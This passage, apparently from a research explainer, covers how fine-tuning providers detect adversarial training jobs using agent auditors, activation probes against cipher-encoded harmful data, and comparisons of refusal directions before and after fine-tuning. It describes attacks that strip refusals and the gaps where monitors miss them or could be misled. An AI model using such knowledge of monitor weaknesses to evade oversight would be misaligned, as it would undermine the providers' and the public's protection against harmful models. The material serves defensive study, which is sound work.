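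The 56.2% detection rate depends heavily on one benign audit with a very high score. There were 100 benign audits, so a 1% false positive rate allows one false alarm. If the provider tolerated none, the full set of tools would catch only 6.2% of adversarial jobs, fewer than with access to the data alone. At a 5% false positive rate, four of the tool sets perform about equally well, so the evidence that the full set is best is weak. The evidence is clearer that an auditor does much better when it can both read the data and test the models.

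The false positive rate is also uncertain. If the 100 audits had been independent, one false alarm would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03% to 5.4%. They covered only five benign models, so the real uncertainty is larger. The researchers also chose the cutoff score using the same audits they reported.

Some of the false alarms were arguably correct, because Egler and colleagues labeled jobs by their purpose, while a provider may care more about what the finished model does. For example, a model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. Training on Alpaca, the public dataset that weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, also counted as benign. Other alarms were plainly mistaken, such as when the agent gave high scores to a model trained on protein data because it mistook the data for false medical information.

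Detection also depends on which model does the auditing. When the agent could only read the data and question the models, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of adversarial jobs at a 1% false positive rate and Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%. The researchers did not use the stronger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the material. A provider running its own auditor could presumably lift such safeguards, and much more capable models are now available.

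In another experiment, combining audits improved detection considerably. Ten agents examined the same job, and an eleventh read their reports and investigated further. Using only the data and the models' answers to their questions, the group detected 49.4% of adversarial jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for one agent with the same tools. Each audit costs about $1 and takes several minutes. The average training job in the study cost $120, so running ten or more audits would add about a tenth to its cost, though this would be expensive for a small job.

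Egler and colleagues don't think the agent is ready for providers to use, because attackers could still often get past it. Attackers might also write training data that misleads the agent. The researchers' own attempts to distract it failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a 1% false positive rate causes trouble when harmful jobs are rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are adversarial, and the auditor performs as it did with the full set of tools:

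adversarial jobs caught: 10 × 0.562 = 5.6

legitimate jobs flagged: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

share of flags that are right: 5.6 / (5.6 + 99.9) = 5.3%

The provider would catch about 6 of the 10 adversarial jobs and flag about 100 legitimate ones, so only about one flagged job in 19 would be adversarial. Blocking every flagged job automatically would turn away about 18 legitimate customers for each attacker it stopped.

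The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were adversarial, about 36% of flags would be right. With only 10 adversarial jobs, the share would also be about 36% if the false positive rate fell to 0.1%, but about 1% if the rate were 5.4%. No provider has published how many of its fine-tuning customers are malicious, so it is hard to say which case is realistic.

A flag is therefore better as a reason to look more closely than as a verdict. For a large provider, having people review about 106 jobs out of 10,000 is manageable. A second automated audit could reduce the number further. If the two audits made independent mistakes with the same rates, requiring both to flag a job would give

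adversarial jobs caught: 10 × 0.562 × 0.562 = 3.2

legitimate jobs flagged: 9,990 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

and about three quarters of the flags would be right. In practice the gain would be smaller, because audits of the same job tend to make the same mistakes. An auditor that takes protein data for false medical advice once will probably do so again. A second check that uses different evidence would help more.

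### What the provider gains from seeing activations

Providers can also monitor a fine-tuning job by reading the model's activations, the internal vectors that ordinary customers can't see. The provider runs both the original and the fine-tuned model, so it can record activations from each on training examples, test questions and later traffic. It doesn't have to tell customers which patterns it looks for.

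Monitoring a model's activations is especially useful when harmful text looks harmless. To answer a disguised request, the model has to work out what the request means, and that meaning may be visible in its activations. Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, tested this on fine-tuning that teaches a model to exchange encoded harmful content. Their benchmark, CIFR (Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness), includes both harmful jobs of this kind and ordinary jobs such as general conversation and questions about proteins.

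They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 70B on each dataset. They then trained a linear probe on activations from several of the resulting models, so that it would learn signs of harm common to those models. The probe uses one layer's activation vector at the last token of an input. Running it on a vector with 8,192 entries takes only 8,192 multiplications, compared with roughly 70 billion for the model to process one token.

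The table shows how often each method judged inputs correctly, as a range across datasets.

| Monitor | Encoded harmful requests | Ordinary fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | 0% to 0.2% | 65.9% to 99.8% |
| A separate Claude model reading the text | 45.8% to 100% | 83.0% to 99.7% |
| The fine-tuned model judging its own input | 87.4% to 99.9% | 86.0% to 99.9% |
| Probe on activations | 96.8% to 100% | 99.6% to 100% |

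The probe averaged over 99% accuracy on the encoded requests. Its lowest score, 96.8%, was on an encoding it had not seen in training. It scored 99.5% on a whole family of unseen encodings. The moderation model missed nearly all of the requests because it can't decode the text. The Claude model did well on most encodings but missed more than half of the requests in one of them, even though it was instructed to look for hidden messages.

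When trained only on plain harmful text, the probe was poor at recognizing encoded requests, but adding one family of encodings to its training data made it much better. A provider would therefore need some idea of how attackers disguise harmful training data before it could build a good probe.

Youstra and colleagues also used directional ablation. They varied the wording of their training prompts with a small Llama model whose refusal direction had been removed, then checked the rewritten prompts with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

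When they removed the direction that the probe used and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe still worked almost perfectly. They could repeat this about 100 times before accuracy fell noticeably. Harmfulness thus seems to be detectable in many directions, even though removing a single direction can often stop refusal. A provider could run several probes that read different directions, since any one probe might miss harm that shows up in other directions.

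The results cover only one class of hidden training on one open model. Youstra and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the probe and try to defeat it, and they say the benchmark covers only some kinds of harm and some encodings.

The probe also classifies individual inputs, but a provider has to judge customers. If the probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless inputs, a business that sent 100,000 of them a day would set off 400 false alarms. The provider would have to look for customers with an unusual number of flags, or pass flagged inputs to a second check, as Anthropic does with cybersecurity traffic on Fable 5.1.

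Probes don't always outperform monitors that use only text. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) cites recent studies in which predictions from activations were no more consistently accurate than predictions from text. Its own experiments showed some benefit from using the model's original activations, including for predicting how a model would respond if it had seen a hint. The advantage is probably largest where a text monitor can't interpret the text, as with encoded requests.

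### Keeping probes accurate after fine-tuning

A customer's fine-tuning changes the model that the probe reads, so a probe that worked on the original model may not work on the new one. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) measures this by training probes on the original versions of two small open models, then testing the unchanged probes after each of twelve kinds of update, including fine-tuning. A provider could test its own probes this way before relying on them for customers' models.

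If a probe stops working after fine-tuning, the provider may be able to train a new one. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that new probes could still separate harmful from harmless examples nearly as well as before fine-tuning, even when fine-tuning had used probes to guide the model's behavior. But training new probes for every customer's model would take extra computing and labeled examples.

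### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A provider can also look for the loss of refusal itself. The simplest way is to measure how far the activations for harmful requests extend along the refusal direction, first in the original model and then in the fine-tuned one. Take the earlier toy direction r = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that a harmful request produces the activation (5, 10) before training and (5, 4) after it:

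before: 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11

after: 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2

A similar drop across many harmful requests would be a warning that the model may refuse less, but not proof, because training can also rotate the refusal direction while the model still refuses. The provider could compute the direction again in the new model and compare it with the original. Xu and Sheng found that the directions were less similar in two models altered to break their safety training than in ordinary fine-tuned versions, but two altered models are too few to set a cutoff for real customers.

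A fine-tuned model can recognize a harmful request without refusing it. *DataShield* (2026), which presents a method for filtering out training data that weakens safety, compares models before and after training on harmless instructions. The trained models' activations still clearly separated harmful from harmless requests, but the models had a stronger tendency to comply. A probe that checks only whether a model recognizes harmful requests could therefore miss weakened refusal, so the provider would also need to measure compliance.

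This kind of comparison could also help providers decide which data to leave out. If a batch of examples pushes activations toward compliance with harmful requests, the provider could drop it or ask the customer about it, even if no single example looks harmful. The provider would need to be careful, since harmless instruction data can have the same effect and the customer may need it.

*CANARY* (2026) looks for harmful training data through its effects on a model's internal states. In one experiment, it compared training on harmful medical advice with training on a harmless legal persona and on random text. Its internal signal did not respond to the persona or the random text, which is encouraging for legitimate customers with unusual data. Tests of the models' answers also had no false alarms, but they detected the harmful advice only when it made up at least 7.5% of the training data.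 At that level, 4 of 30 answers (13.3%) were harmful. A provider that used so few test questions could easily miss a smaller change.

Companies could add most of these comparisons to the tests they already run on finished models, since they have both the original and the fine-tuned model. OpenAI's and Microsoft's public guides describe tests of what the models write, not of their activations. Egler and colleagues expect that tools such as probes and comparisons of the two models' internals would improve their auditor, which could use only text.
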